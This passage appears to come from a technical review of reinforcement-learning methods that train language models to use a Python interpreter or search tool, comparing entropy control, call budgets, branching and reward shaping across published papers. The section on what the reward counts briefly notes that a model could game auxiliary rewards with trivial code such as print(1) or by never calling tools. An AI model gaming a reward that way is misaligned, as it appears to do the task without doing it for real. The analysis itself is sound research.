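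Their second experiment is cleaner because it varied only the upper limit. For a weaker 7-billion-parameter model, raising the limit from 1.28 to 1.315 reached the same accuracy in 60 steps instead of 100. For the stronger 4-billion-parameter model, a limit of 1.35 sped up learning at first but later gave worse results than 1.28. Yu, Yang and colleagues conclude that weaker models need a higher limit. This rule is tentative because they compared only two models, which come from different families. They also didn't test the symmetric limit of 1.2, so the experiment helps to decide how far to raise the limit but not whether to raise it.

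A third result shows that clip-higher can fail to encourage exploration of tool use. Yu, Yang and colleagues applied the same recipe to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model already trained to reason at length in text. The model started with high accuracy and few calls, and the number of calls fell to almost zero during training. Clip-higher lets the probability of an unlikely token rise further after a success, but it doesn't make the model try the interpreter. If reasoning in text already succeeds, GRPO does little to favour the rare rollout that includes a program.

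### The entropy bonus and the two versions of ETIR

An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H$ to the training objective, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's output distribution and $\alpha$ sets the bonus's strength. Unlike clip-higher, it directly rewards the model for spreading out its probabilities, even before any unusual rollout has succeeded. *$S^3$-R1* (2026) trained a model to use a search engine and increased $\alpha$ to stop the model from settling early on a fixed search pattern. It also used clip-higher and capped the penalty on failed rollouts, so the benefit of the bonus alone is unclear.

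The trouble is that the bonus rewards useful and useless variety alike. An even choice between two good tokens has an entropy of 0.69. Now suppose the model gives one good token 95% and spreads the other 5% evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The entropy is

$$-0.95 \ln 0.95 - 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{150{,}000} \approx 0.79$$

so the bonus prefers a 5% chance of nonsense to a real choice between two methods. If every token of a 60-token program had that chance, only $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%, of the programs would contain no stray token. The reward pushes back against this, and a small $\alpha$ limits the damage, but code is less forgiving than prose. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that both entropy bonuses and clip-higher often become unstable, with noticeable drops in reward as entropy rises.

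The two versions of the ETIR paper list the same scores but differ on whether the bonus was on. In the AAAI version, Bai and colleagues say they enabled it, but they give no coefficient and don't explain the change. A retrained model would be unlikely to match every score to the decimal, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

This leaves it unclear whether ETIR trained stably because the entropy bonus was off or even though it was on. Anyone reproducing the method has to try both settings and guess the coefficient for the run with the bonus on. None of the ablations in the AAAI version varies the bonus, so ETIR is not evidence for or against entropy bonuses. There also seems to be no other study with a code interpreter that changes only the bonus, although the experiment would be simple.

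SimpleTIR shows that a bonus isn't necessary. Xue and colleagues set its coefficient to zero and relied on sampling 16 rollouts per problem at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Larger groups are more likely to include rare approaches. An approach that the model uses 1% of the time appears in 15% of groups of 16, about twice the share for groups of eight, but groups of 16 require twice as many rollouts.

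Training on a wider mix of problems may also help. Yu, Yang and colleagues compared training on 30,000 mathematics, science and programming problems with training on 17,000 mathematics problems. Entropy stayed higher with the mixed set, and the model passed 50% on AIME 2025 within 150 steps instead of 220. However, the mixed set was also larger, and the higher entropy might only reflect less certain predictions on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

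### Raising the call budget from two to four

A tool-call budget exists mainly to control cost. Li, Tang and colleagues set one in CoRT to limit the computation spent on rollouts, and *AgentMath* (2025) caps the calls for each problem partly to make better use of its samples. Bai and colleagues argue that the budget also shapes what the model learns. In ETIR, the budget $B(N)$ at training step $N$ can stay the same or rise, but never fall:

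$$B(0) = 2, \qquad B(N+1) \ge B(N), \qquad B(N) \le 4$$

They illustrate the idea with the counting problem. With a low fixed budget, the model uses its one call to find that 466 numbers are divisible by 3 or by 5. It then has to count the multiples of 15 without code, gets 65 instead of 66, and answers 401. With a high fixed budget, it correctly counts 333 multiples of 3, 199 of 5 and 66 of 15, but then makes an unnecessary fourth call to count the multiples of 75 and answers 13. With a rising budget, it makes two calls, gets 466 and 66, and subtracts to get the correct answer, 400.

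These are single examples, and the ablation gives a more mixed picture:

| Budget during training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlymMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 83.1 | 38.8 | 29.4 |
| Fixed at 3 | 83.5 | 39.7 | 30.1 |
| Fixed at 4 | 84.8 | 40.7 | 30.6 |
| Rising from 2 to 4 | 86.4 | 42.3 | 31.6 |

The rising budget did best on all three benchmarks, but a fixed budget of four calls achieved about half of the same gain over a fixed budget of two. The rising budget's lead over the fixed budget of four is 1.0 to 1.6 points. That is about eight answers each on MATH500 and AIME 2024, which could easily be chance variation between training runs. Among the fixed budgets, larger budgets always did better, so if a generous budget encourages harmful extra calls, the harm doesn't outweigh the benefit at four.

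### Does a fixed budget make responses alike?

Bai and colleagues attribute the result to a rising budget keeping the model's responses varied for longer, but the table shows only accuracy. A direct test would compare the number of distinct methods in each group, the spread of call counts, or pass@k at several points in training.

A low starting budget can only narrow what the model is able to try, because every rollout that fits within two calls also fits within four. The explanation therefore works only if each increase disrupts a habit the model has already formed. ETIR's training curves give this some support, since responses first became shorter and then grew longer as the model used the extra calls. But the share of responses with code rose from over 85% to nearly 100%, so the model's choice between code and text became more uniform even as the budget rose.

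Stability is an equally plausible explanation, which Bai and colleagues also mention. With fewer calls at the start, less interpreter output enters the context while the model is still learning to handle it. This should mean fewer unlikely tokens and less noise in the early updates, according to SimpleTIR's account of collapse. The rising budget would then work as a curriculum that starts with short interactions, regardless of its effect on diversity. Drawing the budget at random from two to four for each problem could help separate the explanations, because it would vary the budget throughout training without starting with the easier settings. It should work about as well as the rising budget if variety is what matters, and worse if the order does.

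The trained model also made few calls. On the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, ETIR wrote an average of 1.47 programs in its correct responses and 2.11 in its incorrect ones. These averages suggest that the model often stops well short of four calls, which limits how much the last increase can matter. Harder problems probably lead to both more calls and more errors, so the difference between the averages doesn't mean that extra calls cause errors.

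### Turn limits in SimpleTIR

Xue and colleagues trained SimpleTIR with limits of 1, 5 and 10 turns. MATH500 scores rose with the limit, but AIME 2024 scores did not clearly improve, even though AIME is the harder exam. The researchers suggest that some problems need only a few steps, while others need repeated feedback from the interpreter.

Even with a one-turn limit, a model could use the interpreter to compute its answer, because Xue and colleagues added a function to every program that let the code submit the final answer. The model couldn't read the output and respond to it. Many AIME problems have an integer answer that one good program can find, and for these a second turn would help mainly when the first program fails.

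The 10-turn run continued from step 200 of the 5-turn run, and Xue and colleagues didn't train a model with 10 turns from the start, so comparing the two runs doesn't show whether a rising turn limit works better than a fixed one. Their usual recipe also raises the maximum response length from 16,000 to 24,000 tokens along with the turn limit, which could help by itself. In the multi-turn runs, the average number of turns rose quickly at first and then levelled off well below five. As with ETIR, most rollouts used fewer turns than allowed, so the higher limit could matter only for a minority of them.

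Later systems allow far more calls. Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 128 per rollout, and their model scored much higher than either ETIR or SimpleTIR, so a model can learn to use the interpreter well without a tight budget in training. The higher limit may not be the reason for the higher scores, because their model was also larger and had stronger initial training.

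## Exploration around individual tool calls

Clip-higher, entropy bonuses and call budgets affect a whole rollout. Several newer methods act at particular points, often just after a tool returns its output, because the model tends to be uncertain there. Some of these methods sample more continuations after an uncertain call, while others reward calls that leave the model more certain.

### Entropy after a tool call

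Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, measured next-token entropy in two agents, one with a search engine and one with a Python interpreter. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each call, and more after search results than after Python output. They attribute the rise to the difference between tool output and the model's own text, and point out that Python usually returns only a few numbers.

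In *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged entropy over all the reasoning between two calls and found that this average often falls. They had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each call was useful. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solving mathematics problems, average entropy fell by 0.037 nats after useful calls and rose by 0.018 nats after poor ones. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, for which average entropy rose very slightly after useful search calls.

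Both findings can hold in the same rollout. Suppose token entropy averages 0.40 nats over the 200 tokens before a call, 1.0 over the first 30 tokens after it, and 0.25 over the next 170. The average over the 200 tokens after the call is then 0.36, which is lower than before the call despite the spike.

Entropy after a tool call also depends on the type of output. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on everyday app tasks, such as changing an alarm. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model's first 20 tokens after a tool error had 0.235 nats more entropy than those after an ordinary turn, one that neither failed nor advanced the task. GRPO training cut this difference to 0.129 nats. With the paper's own training method, tokens 21 to 60 after a turn that advanced the task had 0.093 nats less entropy than those after an ordinary turn.

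Low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *AlphaDiana* (2026) ran one model under several agent programs. Long, wrong attempts had low entropy under one tool-using program but higher entropy than correct attempts under another.

### Branching after uncertain outputs

ARPO, the method that Dong and colleagues propose, spends part of its sampling budget on new continuations of existing rollouts. With a budget of 16, for example, the model starts eight rollouts and keeps eight in reserve. The trainer records the entropy of each rollout's first few tokens. After every tool output, the model writes a few more tokens, and the trainer computes

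$$P_t = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta H_t$$

where $\Delta H_t$ is the normalised change in entropy since the start of the rollout, $\alpha$ a base value and $\beta$ the weight on entropy. If $P_t$ exceeds a threshold, the model samples several continuations from that point. If some of the reserve is left at the end, the trainer spends it on complete new rollouts. The paper normalises by dividing by the vocabulary size, which would make $\Delta H_t$ negligible for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, so the software probably uses another scale.

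In the counting problem, after the program prints `333 199 66`, one branch might subtract the 66 once and get 466, while another subtracts it twice and gets 400. Both branches start from the same program, so the difference in reward must come from what followed it.

Ordinary GRPO advantages already account for the shared text. In the earlier group of eight rollouts with two correct, each correct rollout had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If four of the eight share a first program and one of those four succeeds, the advantages applied to that program add up to about zero. Training then makes the successful continuation more likely without changing the program's probability much. Dong and colleagues also tried explicitly averaging the advantages over shared text, but plain GRPO got higher rewards.

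Branching saves tool calls because the branches don't repeat the calls made before they split. On Qwen2.5-7B, Dong and colleagues' method, ARPO, used about half as many tool calls in training as GRPO. It averaged 58.3% accuracy over ten mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for GRPO. On AIME 2024, ARPO scored 30.0% and GRPO scored 23.3%, a difference of two problems.

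A budget of 16 rollouts worked best when eight were initial rollouts. Accuracy dropped when all 16 were complete rollouts with no branching, so branching itself seems to help. The evidence that entropy identifies the right calls to branch after is weaker. Accuracy improved as the weight on entropy rose to 0.4 and was lower at 1.0, but the main experiments don't compare this method with branching after randomly chosen calls.

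Later methods branch at different points. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes AEPO, a related method that manages entropy both when branching and when updating the weights. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) branches at the most uncertain step boundaries and keeps the branches at least 64 tokens apart. It chooses these points using entropy rather than a learned estimate of success, which would need another network and be unreliable early in training.

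Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization*, object that the decisive choice may come before a call or long after it, and that an uncertain choice may not affect the answer. They use entropy across the whole response only to find candidate positions for branching. They then adjust the size of the advantages, but never their sign, according to the standard deviation of the rewards among branches that continue the same text. If four branches score 1, 0, 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.5. If all four score the same, it is 0, however uncertain the model was. This measures more directly whether a choice affects the answer, but four branches are a small sample, and even if each has an independent 50% chance of success, all four will score the same one time in eight.

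### Inserting code into a text solution

ARPO can't branch after a call if the model never makes one, a common problem with models already trained to reason at length in text. DART, the method in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, deals with this by opening a code block for the model.

The model first writes two complete solutions. The trainer finds the six most uncertain positions that follow the end of a clause, ignoring the last 20% of each solution. It pairs these positions with a set of hints, such as "maybe using python here is a good idea", each of which ends by opening a Python block. It then samples one pair, favouring hints to which the model assigns a high probability at that position. The model writes two separate continuations from that point, each with its own program, which the interpreter runs before the model finishes the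 solution. Repeating this three times adds six tool-using rollouts to the original two.

The result is a tree in which each node $s$ is a stretch of text between two splits. Its value $r(s)$ is the share of correct answers among all the rollouts that pass through it, and its advantage is

$$A(s) = \big[r(s) - r(\text{root})\big] + \big[r(s) - r(\text{parent})\big]$$

The first bracket compares the node with the whole tree, and the second compares it with its parent, the text from which it split. Suppose half of the rollouts in a tree succeed. A successful branch gets an advantage of $0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25$ if only a quarter of the rollouts through its parent succeed, but $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$ if three-quarters do. GRPO would give both branches the same advantage.

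These are the single-attempt scores for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, along with its average number of calls on AIME 2024:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 69.2 | 61.5 | 65.5 | 0 |
| Reward for early code | 70.6 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 10.1 |
| DART | 73.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 10.7 |
| DART, random positions | 66.8 | 60.3 | 61.2 | 9.8 |
| DART, GRPO advantages | 70.6 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 6.8 |

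The best evidence that entropy is useful for choosing where to explore is the random-position run, which made nearly as many calls as the full method but scored lower than text-only training. DART's advantage over other tool-use methods is less certain, because on Qwen3-8B, rewarding early code led to higher scores than DART on both AIME exams.

At the start of training, at least one of six tool-using rollouts succeeded while both text rollouts failed on 36% of the training problems. This share later rose to about 60%. Part of it comes from having more tool-using rollouts than text ones. If both kinds were equally likely to succeed, independent rollouts would produce this pattern on at most 47% of problems. The initial 36% is below that limit, so only the later 60% is evidence that the interpreter helped.

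### Testing TAO-RL's entropy term

TAO-RL, from *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, samples ordinary rollouts and changes how the trainer uses them. It first drops rollouts that have both a wrong answer and no successful tool call. As written, the rule also drops wrong rollouts that never called the interpreter, so training would never penalise wrong answers reached without code. This favours answering without code. Any such effect was probably small, since the trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged slightly more calls than one trained with void-turn filtering.

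TAO-RL also removes groups in which all rollouts are correct or all are wrong. Their advantages are already zero, so this removes no reward signal, but it does exempt these rollouts from the KL penalty in the published loss. Because the loss is an average, removing half the groups also doubles the gradient from the rest, although optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor. *DAPO* adds new reward signal by replacing the removed groups with ones that contain both correct and wrong rollouts, but TAO-RL's published algorithm does not replace them.

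For the remaining rollouts, TAO-RL adjusts the advantage of each token:

$$\tilde{A}_t = \hat{A}_t\,(1 + a\,g_t\,h_t), \qquad h_t = \frac{H_t - \operatorname{mean}(H)}{\operatorname{std}(H)}$$

The gate $g_t$ is 1 for the most uncertain 20% of tokens after a tool call and 0 elsewhere. $H_t$ is the token's entropy, and $a = 0.01$ sets the strength.

This term multiplies the advantage, so it strengthens penalties as well as rewards, although the paper calls it an exploration bonus. For a token three standard deviations above the mean, the factor is 1.03, which changes an advantage of +1.73 to +1.78 and one of −0.58 to about −0.59. Unlike a real entropy bonus, the term only makes the model learn slightly faster at uncertain tokens, which can reduce exploration. When the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens, entropy is at its maximum, so a stronger update in either direction lowers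 it further.

The ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, scored by avg@16, suggests that filtering accounts for most of the gain:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use without either component | 10.6 | 10.4 | 42.1 |
| Filtering only | 29.2 | 21.3 | 76.9 |
| Entropy term, malformed code removed | 35.8 | 22.3 | 78.6 |
| Full TAO-RL | 35.4 | 24.0 | 78.8 |

No row isolates the effect of the entropy term, because the run that tests it also removed rollouts with malformed code. Changing some advantages by about 3% seems unlikely to account for a gain of several points.

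TAO-RL scored 2.1 points higher on AIME 2024 than a rerun of SimpleTIR, which scored 33.3. But Xue and colleagues reported 50.5 for SimpleTIR with the same base model, so the rerun may understate SimpleTIR's performance.

### Rewarding lower entropy

Li, Wang and colleagues' method, TEPO, rewards calls after which average entropy falls. It comes in two versions. The first scales the reward of the whole rollout:

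$$r_i = F_1 \cdot \frac{m_i}{n_i}$$

$F_1$ measures how well the answer matches the known one, $n_i$ is the number of calls, and $m_i$ is the number of calls that reduced entropy. A rollout without calls gets $F_1$. A rollout that calls a tool can therefore never get a higher reward than one that gives the same answer without calls, and a single call that fails to reduce entropy lowers its reward.

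The second version gives each call its own reward:

$$r_{i,k} = F_1\,(1 + \alpha I_{i,k})$$

$I_{i,k}$ is 1 if call $k$ reduced entropy and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The trainer converts this reward into an advantage for the reasoning just before the call. If a faulty program returns 466 and makes the model confident in the wrong answer, the reward is still zero. But if the model has already found 400, a redundant check that makes it more certain can earn the bonus.

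Li and colleagues compared both versions with GRPO and ARPO on two mathematics and three question-answering benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Calls | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.9 | 1.97 | 36.4 | 2.02 |
| ARPO | 37.9 | 1.67 | 37.4 | 1.79 |
| TEPO, whole rollout | 37.8 | 1.64 | 36.4 | 1.66 |
| TEPO, each call | 42.4 | 3.99 | 39.0 | 3.60 |

The whole-rollout version is reported to cut calls by 72%. That figure is the difference in calls divided by TEPO's own number of calls, and the baseline includes models that had no reinforcement learning. Dividing by the baseline instead, as is usual, gives reductions of 35% and 48% for the two models. Compared with ARPO alone, the reductions are 2% and 7%.

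The per-call version was the most accurate, but it made about twice as many calls as GRPO. Its published formulas assign advantages only to text that precedes a call, so they may encourage tool calls in general. Giving the bonus to randomly chosen calls would test whether lower entropy matters.

Training also made the entropy signal less informative. Before reinforcement learning, entropy on deep-search tasks fell by an average of 0.003 nats after poor calls and 0.025 after useful ones. After training with the whole-rollout reward, it fell by 0.041 after poor calls and 0.067 after useful ones. The gap remained, but TEPO rewards a decrease of any size. The share of useful calls rose only from 14.0% to 16.4% with the whole-rollout reward and to 18.5% with the per-call reward.

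### Whether the findings conflict

The entropy measurements are compatible, and so are many of the training methods. ARPO and TEPO can be combined, for example, because ARPO changes where extra rollouts are sampled and TEPO changes which calls are rewarded. A trainer using both could branch after a confusing output and then reward the branch that resolves the confusion. TAO-RL's term doesn't directly conflict with TEPO either, because the term doesn't reward high entropy.

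The results can't rank all four methods because their set-ups differed. ARPO and TEPO used fine-tuned models with search and Python, and question answering made up much of their evaluation. DART and TAO-RL used only Python, DART with thinking models and TAO-RL with base models. ARPO and TEPO had the most similar set-ups. In a comparison of the two, TEPO's per-call version scored higher by 4.5 points on Qwen and 1.6 on Llama, but the difference was only 0.4 points on three harder search benchmarks. ARPO also scored below GRPO on Qwen in this comparison, although it had beaten GRPO in the original study, so its advantage seems to depend on the training and evaluation set-up.

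For a model that uses only a code interpreter, DART's random-position test is better evidence than ARPO's or TEPO's averages. The test supports using uncertainty to decide where to try code, but not rewarding uncertainty itself.

### Correcting failed rollouts

Branching doesn't help if every branch fails. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) corrects a failed rollout only when its whole group scores zero. The model being trained makes the correction itself, in three roles. The validator is given the evaluation criteria and looks for the step that derailed the attempt. The corrector rewrites that step in the model's own style, and the verifier rejects corrections that reveal hidden information or don't follow from the visible history. The corrected rollout then replaces one of the failures in the group.

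With eight rollouts, a successful correction changes the advantages from all zeros to +2.65 for the corrected rollout and −0.38 for each of the other seven. This is no longer an ordinary policy gradient, because the model is in effect imitating a correction that it probably would not have produced without help. If the model would take the corrected action once in a thousand attempts, normal sampling would rarely provide a chance to reinforce it, but intervention can supply it whenever the group fails.

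DART does something similar with its hints. Its loss leaves out the interpreter's output but apparently includes the hints, so a successful rollout also teaches the model to write the sentence that starts the call. That is probably why the trained model calls Python even when it gets no hints.

Whether the model learns something useful depends on whether the visible text justifies the correction. In the counting problem, "subtract the multiples of 15 from both lists" is a step the model can learn to work out. If the corrector knows the answer and simply writes "the count is 400", the model learns to state numbers without support. Chen and colleagues found that such leaks matter. These are single-attempt success rates for Qwen3-8B on map navigation and telecom customer service:

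| Training | Navigation | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.3 | 36.8 |
| Intervention | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| Without the verifier | 26.0 | 38.6 |
| Without the perplexity limit | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Without token reweighting | 55.3 | 60.5 |

The perplexity limit of 5 rejects a correction if the model, without the tutor's information, assigns the correction's tokens a geometric mean probability below 0.2. Token reweighting gives more weight to the words most characteristic of the correction. On 20 hard tasks, corrections from a much larger model worked less well than self-correction, apparently because they were less like what the smaller model would write.

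On navigation, the model's success rate before any intervention rose during training and overtook GRPO's, so the model did learn to succeed without help. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, adding hints or a reference solution to the group didn't prevent collapse. The perplexity limit can't fully explain the difference, since intervention beat GRPO even without the limit. Hao and colleagues also used much smaller models and had no verifier.

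None of the intervention tasks used a code interpreter to solve mathematics problems. The evaluation criteria for customer service can list the actions an agent must take, which helps the validator find the faulty step. In competition mathematics, the trainer usually has only the final answer. Knowing that a count should be 400, for example, doesn't reveal which line of the program is wrong. It also makes it more tempting to write a correction by working backwards from the answer.

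## What the reward counts

Branching and correction change which rollouts the model produces, and the reward determines which of them it learns to repeat. Some trainers add a smaller term to the outcome reward for code that runs without errors, for calling the interpreter at all, or for calling it only a few times. A model can easily satisfy any of these terms without writing useful code. `print(1)` always runs and counts as a call, and a model that never writes code makes the fewest calls possible.

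### Why some trainers add to the outcome reward

An outcome reward gives a crashed program full credit if the rollout still ends with the right answer. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with an answer-only reward to train two models to use Python, and tracked the share of tool calls in correct rollouts that failed. The share fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The models had learned to reach correct answers despite errors, but they used extra tokens on repairs.

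Shang and colleagues still kept the answer-only reward. They argue that rewards for individual steps and penalties for errors need careful manual tuning, that the model may exploit them, and that they can discourage it from trying code early on, when it still makes many mistakes. They had a related problem when they tried to select against correct rollouts with repetitive text. Their detector also flagged pairs of similar tool calls with different inputs, which the model was using to check its results, and reasoning scores fell.

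### Two penalties for failing code

CoRT adds a penalty for failing code to the outcome reward:

$$R = R_a + \omega R_c$$

$R_a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. $R_c$ is −1 if every program in the rollout fails and 0 otherwise, and $\omega$ is the weight of this penalty. Li, Tang and colleagues added the penalty to stop the model from getting stuck in a loop of failing programs. With $\omega = 0.1$, their two 1.5-billion-parameter models peaked at 43.1% and 41.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.9% and 38.3% without the penalty. These gains are modest, at about 25 and 13 answers out of 480. A weight of 0.5 made results worse.

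Li and colleagues tested subtracting 0.5 from ToRL's usual reward of +1 or −1 whenever a response contained code that didn't run, and found no improvement. They suspect the penalty pushed the model towards overly simple programs, which rarely crash but may not solve the problem.

GRPO removes the scale of the reward, so what matters is the size of the penalty relative to the gap between a right and a wrong answer:

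| Penalty | Gap between right and wrong | Penalty as a share of the gap | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRT, 0.1 | 1 | 10% | Higher |
| ToRL, 0.5 | 2 | 25% | No gain |
| CoRT, 0.5 | 1 | 50% | Lower |

By this measure the results are consistent, in that a light penalty helped and a heavy one hurt. But three settings from two projects are weak evidence, and there is another explanation. ToRL allowed one call per response by default, so its model could not get stuck in a loop of failing calls. CoRT's penalty may have helped because it addressed that problem.

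### When clean code outranks useful debugging

A penalty can also rank wrong answers in the wrong order. Suppose a model may make two calls on the counting problem, where the correct answer is 400, and produces these four rollouts:

| Rollout | Answer reward | With ToRL's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One clean program; answers 400 | +1 | +1 |
| A program fails, the repaired version runs; answers 400 | +1 | +0.5 |
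| One clean program that keeps the multiples of 15; answers 466 | −1 | −1 |
| A program fails, the repaired version prints `333 199 66`; a slip in the subtraction gives 390 | −1 | −1.5 |

The last rollout has the right method and numbers and needs only one correct subtraction, while the third solves a different problem. With the answer reward alone, both wrong rollouts have an advantage of −1. Adding the penalty ranks the third rollout higher, with −0.73 for its clean program and −1.21 for the last rollout's debugged one. CoRT's rule avoids this particular mistake because the debugged program ran.

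The distortion is worse when every answer in the group is wrong. If four of eight rollouts answer 466 with clean code and the other four answer 390 after debugging, the answer reward alone gives no gradient. With ToRL's penalty, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.25, so the rollouts that answer 466 get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The update therefore makes a wrong method more likely. Reducing the penalty to 0.01 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. CoRT's penalty has the same weakness when only some rollouts in a failed group have a working program. Skipping all-wrong groups before adding the penalty would prevent this.

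### Failing code in ETIR's responses

ETIR's reward depends only on the answer, and Bai and colleagues checked how often code failed in 960 of the trained model's responses to AIME problems:

| | Correct responses (345) | Incorrect responses (615) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one program failed | 39.4% | 64.0% |
| All programs ran | 60.6% | 36.0% |
| The last program ran | 65.5% | 40.2% |

Whether code runs is a poor substitute for whether it computes the right thing. Every program ran in about 221 of the incorrect responses, so a penalty for failing code would not affect them, but it would reduce the reward of about 136 correct responses.

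Bai and colleagues argue that errors can help, because an error message prompts the model to revise its program, whereas a flawed program that runs returns a wrong number that the model then uses. The claim about flawed programs that run is plausible, but the counts offer little support for the claim about error messages. Of the 136 correct responses that included a failed program, only about 17 ended with a program that ran. In the other 119 or so, the last program failed, so the answer must have come from text or from an earlier program. Responses with a failing program were also right only 26% of the time, compared with 49% when all the code ran.

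That difference doesn't prove that errors hurt, either, since hard problems probably cause both more crashes and more wrong answers. To test this directly, one could stop rollouts at their first error and sample many continuations from there, then replace the faulty program and its error message with a working program and its output, and sample again. If errors help, continuations from the error message should succeed more often.

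The share of code that runs can rise even when training doesn't reward it. It rose steadily in ToRL's answer-only training, but in ETIR's it rose for about 100 steps and then declined while the reward kept rising. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to more frequent revision as the call budget grew.

### Choosing among correct rollouts

Shang and colleagues found a way to discourage errors without changing the reward. For each problem, the model produces 32 rollouts and the trainer keeps 16. It keeps half of the failures, chosen at random, so that the model still sees varied mistakes. It also keeps half of the successes, but favours those with fewer faulty tool calls and cleaner formatting. The chance of selecting a success is inversely proportional to a penalty score, whose tool-use part is

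$$p_{\text{err}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if the rollout makes no calls}\\ \text{failed calls} / \text{all calls} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A second part of the score covers missing or repeated answer tags. If the formatting is clean, a correct rollout that makes no calls scores 0.5. One in which one of four calls fails scores 0.25, so the trainer is twice as likely to select it. This mildly encourages tool use, but a rollout that fails once and then repairs its program scores 0.5, the same as a solution in text alone.

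Suppose 12 of the 32 rollouts are correct. The trainer keeps 6 successes and 10 failures, so the success rate is still 37.5% and each kept rollout has the same advantage as it would without the selection. The selection biases the update towards tidy successes, as intended, but it can't rank one wrong answer above another, and if all 32 rollouts fail, there is still no gradient.

Over 300 training steps, resampling gave higher accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 than ordinary GRPO with tools, and shorter responses. Tool errors also kept falling with resampling after they had levelled off with ordinary GRPO. However, resampling selected from 32 rollouts per problem, while the baseline sampled only 16. Training a baseline on all 32 would show whether selection is a good use of the extra computation. Keeping a random 16 of the 32 would not make the comparison fairer, because the baseline would still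 train on 16 unselected rollouts.

### Encouraging earlier calls

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) wanted the model to stop calling the interpreter only at the end and to use code to explore the problem. They first added a reward bonus for correct rollouts that called the interpreter earlier than others in the group, and the training reward collapsed.

Their explanation is the same normalisation effect as in the failed group above, but in a group where every rollout succeeds. If all eight rollouts are correct, their advantages depend only on when they called the interpreter, and about half get a negative advantage just because they called it later than average.

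Lin and Xu's alternative, ASPO, computes the advantage from correctness alone and then adjusts it for correct rollouts that contain code:

$$A_i = A_{\text{correct},i} + \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\delta\,\frac{p_i - \operatorname{mean}(p)}{\operatorname{mean}(L)},\ -kA_{\text{correct},i},\ kA_{\text{correct},i}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of the first call and $L$ the response length, both in tokens. The coefficient $\delta$ is negative, so earlier calls raise the advantage, and $k$ limits the adjustment. Suppose $\delta = -2$, $k = 0.7$, the average response has 8,000 tokens and the average first call comes at token 4,000. If a correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and makes its first call at token 1,000, the adjustment is +0.75, which the limit reduces to +0.7, for a total of +1.7. If it makes its first call at token 5,000, the adjustment is −0.25, for a total of +0.75. Since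 $k$ is below 1, a correct rollout in a mixed group keeps a positive advantage. In an all-correct group, $A_{\text{correct},i}$ is zero, so the adjustment is also zero.

ASPO made Qwen3-8B call code much earlier and more often. On AIME 2025, the average first call moved from about token 4,000 to token 1,000, and the average number of code rounds rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On the exam's last problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13, and a quarter of the responses contained more than 20. Training stayed stable, and Lin and Xu found no trivial programs inserted to collect the bonus. But accuracy did not measurably change. The experiment shows that a trainer can safely steer when a model uses code, but not that earlier use solves more problems. The change may well be a step backwards for an operator who pays for every call.

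### Too many calls and too few

*Learning When Not to Act* (June 2026) defines "tool abuse" as a model making tool calls when it could do about as well without them. The model trained with ASPO might meet that definition. A fixed penalty per call could reduce such calls, but it would also discourage the model from using tools on problems where it needs them, so the paper's method, EAPO, makes the penalty depend on the problem's difficulty.

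In each group of 16 rollouts, at least two have to solve the problem without tools. The prompt forbids tools and the software refuses to run them. This shows whether the model needed a tool at all. If $d$ is the share of the group that fails, $c_i$ the number of calls in rollout $i$ and $c_{\min}$ the lowest number in any correct rollout, the reward becomes

$$\tilde{R}_i = \big[d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(c_i - c_{\min})}\big]R_i$$

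With $\beta = 0.2$, a correct rollout that makes three more calls than necessary keeps 61% of its reward if 14 of the 16 rollouts succeed, and 94% if only two do. Because the factor multiplies the reward, a rollout that gets a mathematics problem wrong still receives zero, however few calls it makes.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with accuracy for mathematics and a word-overlap score (F1) for question answering:

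| Benchmarks | GRPO score | GRPO calls | EAPO score | EAPO calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.8 | 1.08 | 92.0 | 1.01 |
| Average of five mathematics sets | 60.2 | 0.96 | 63.5 | 0.99 |
| Average of four question-answering sets | 46.8 | 2.87 | 51.6 | 2.08 |

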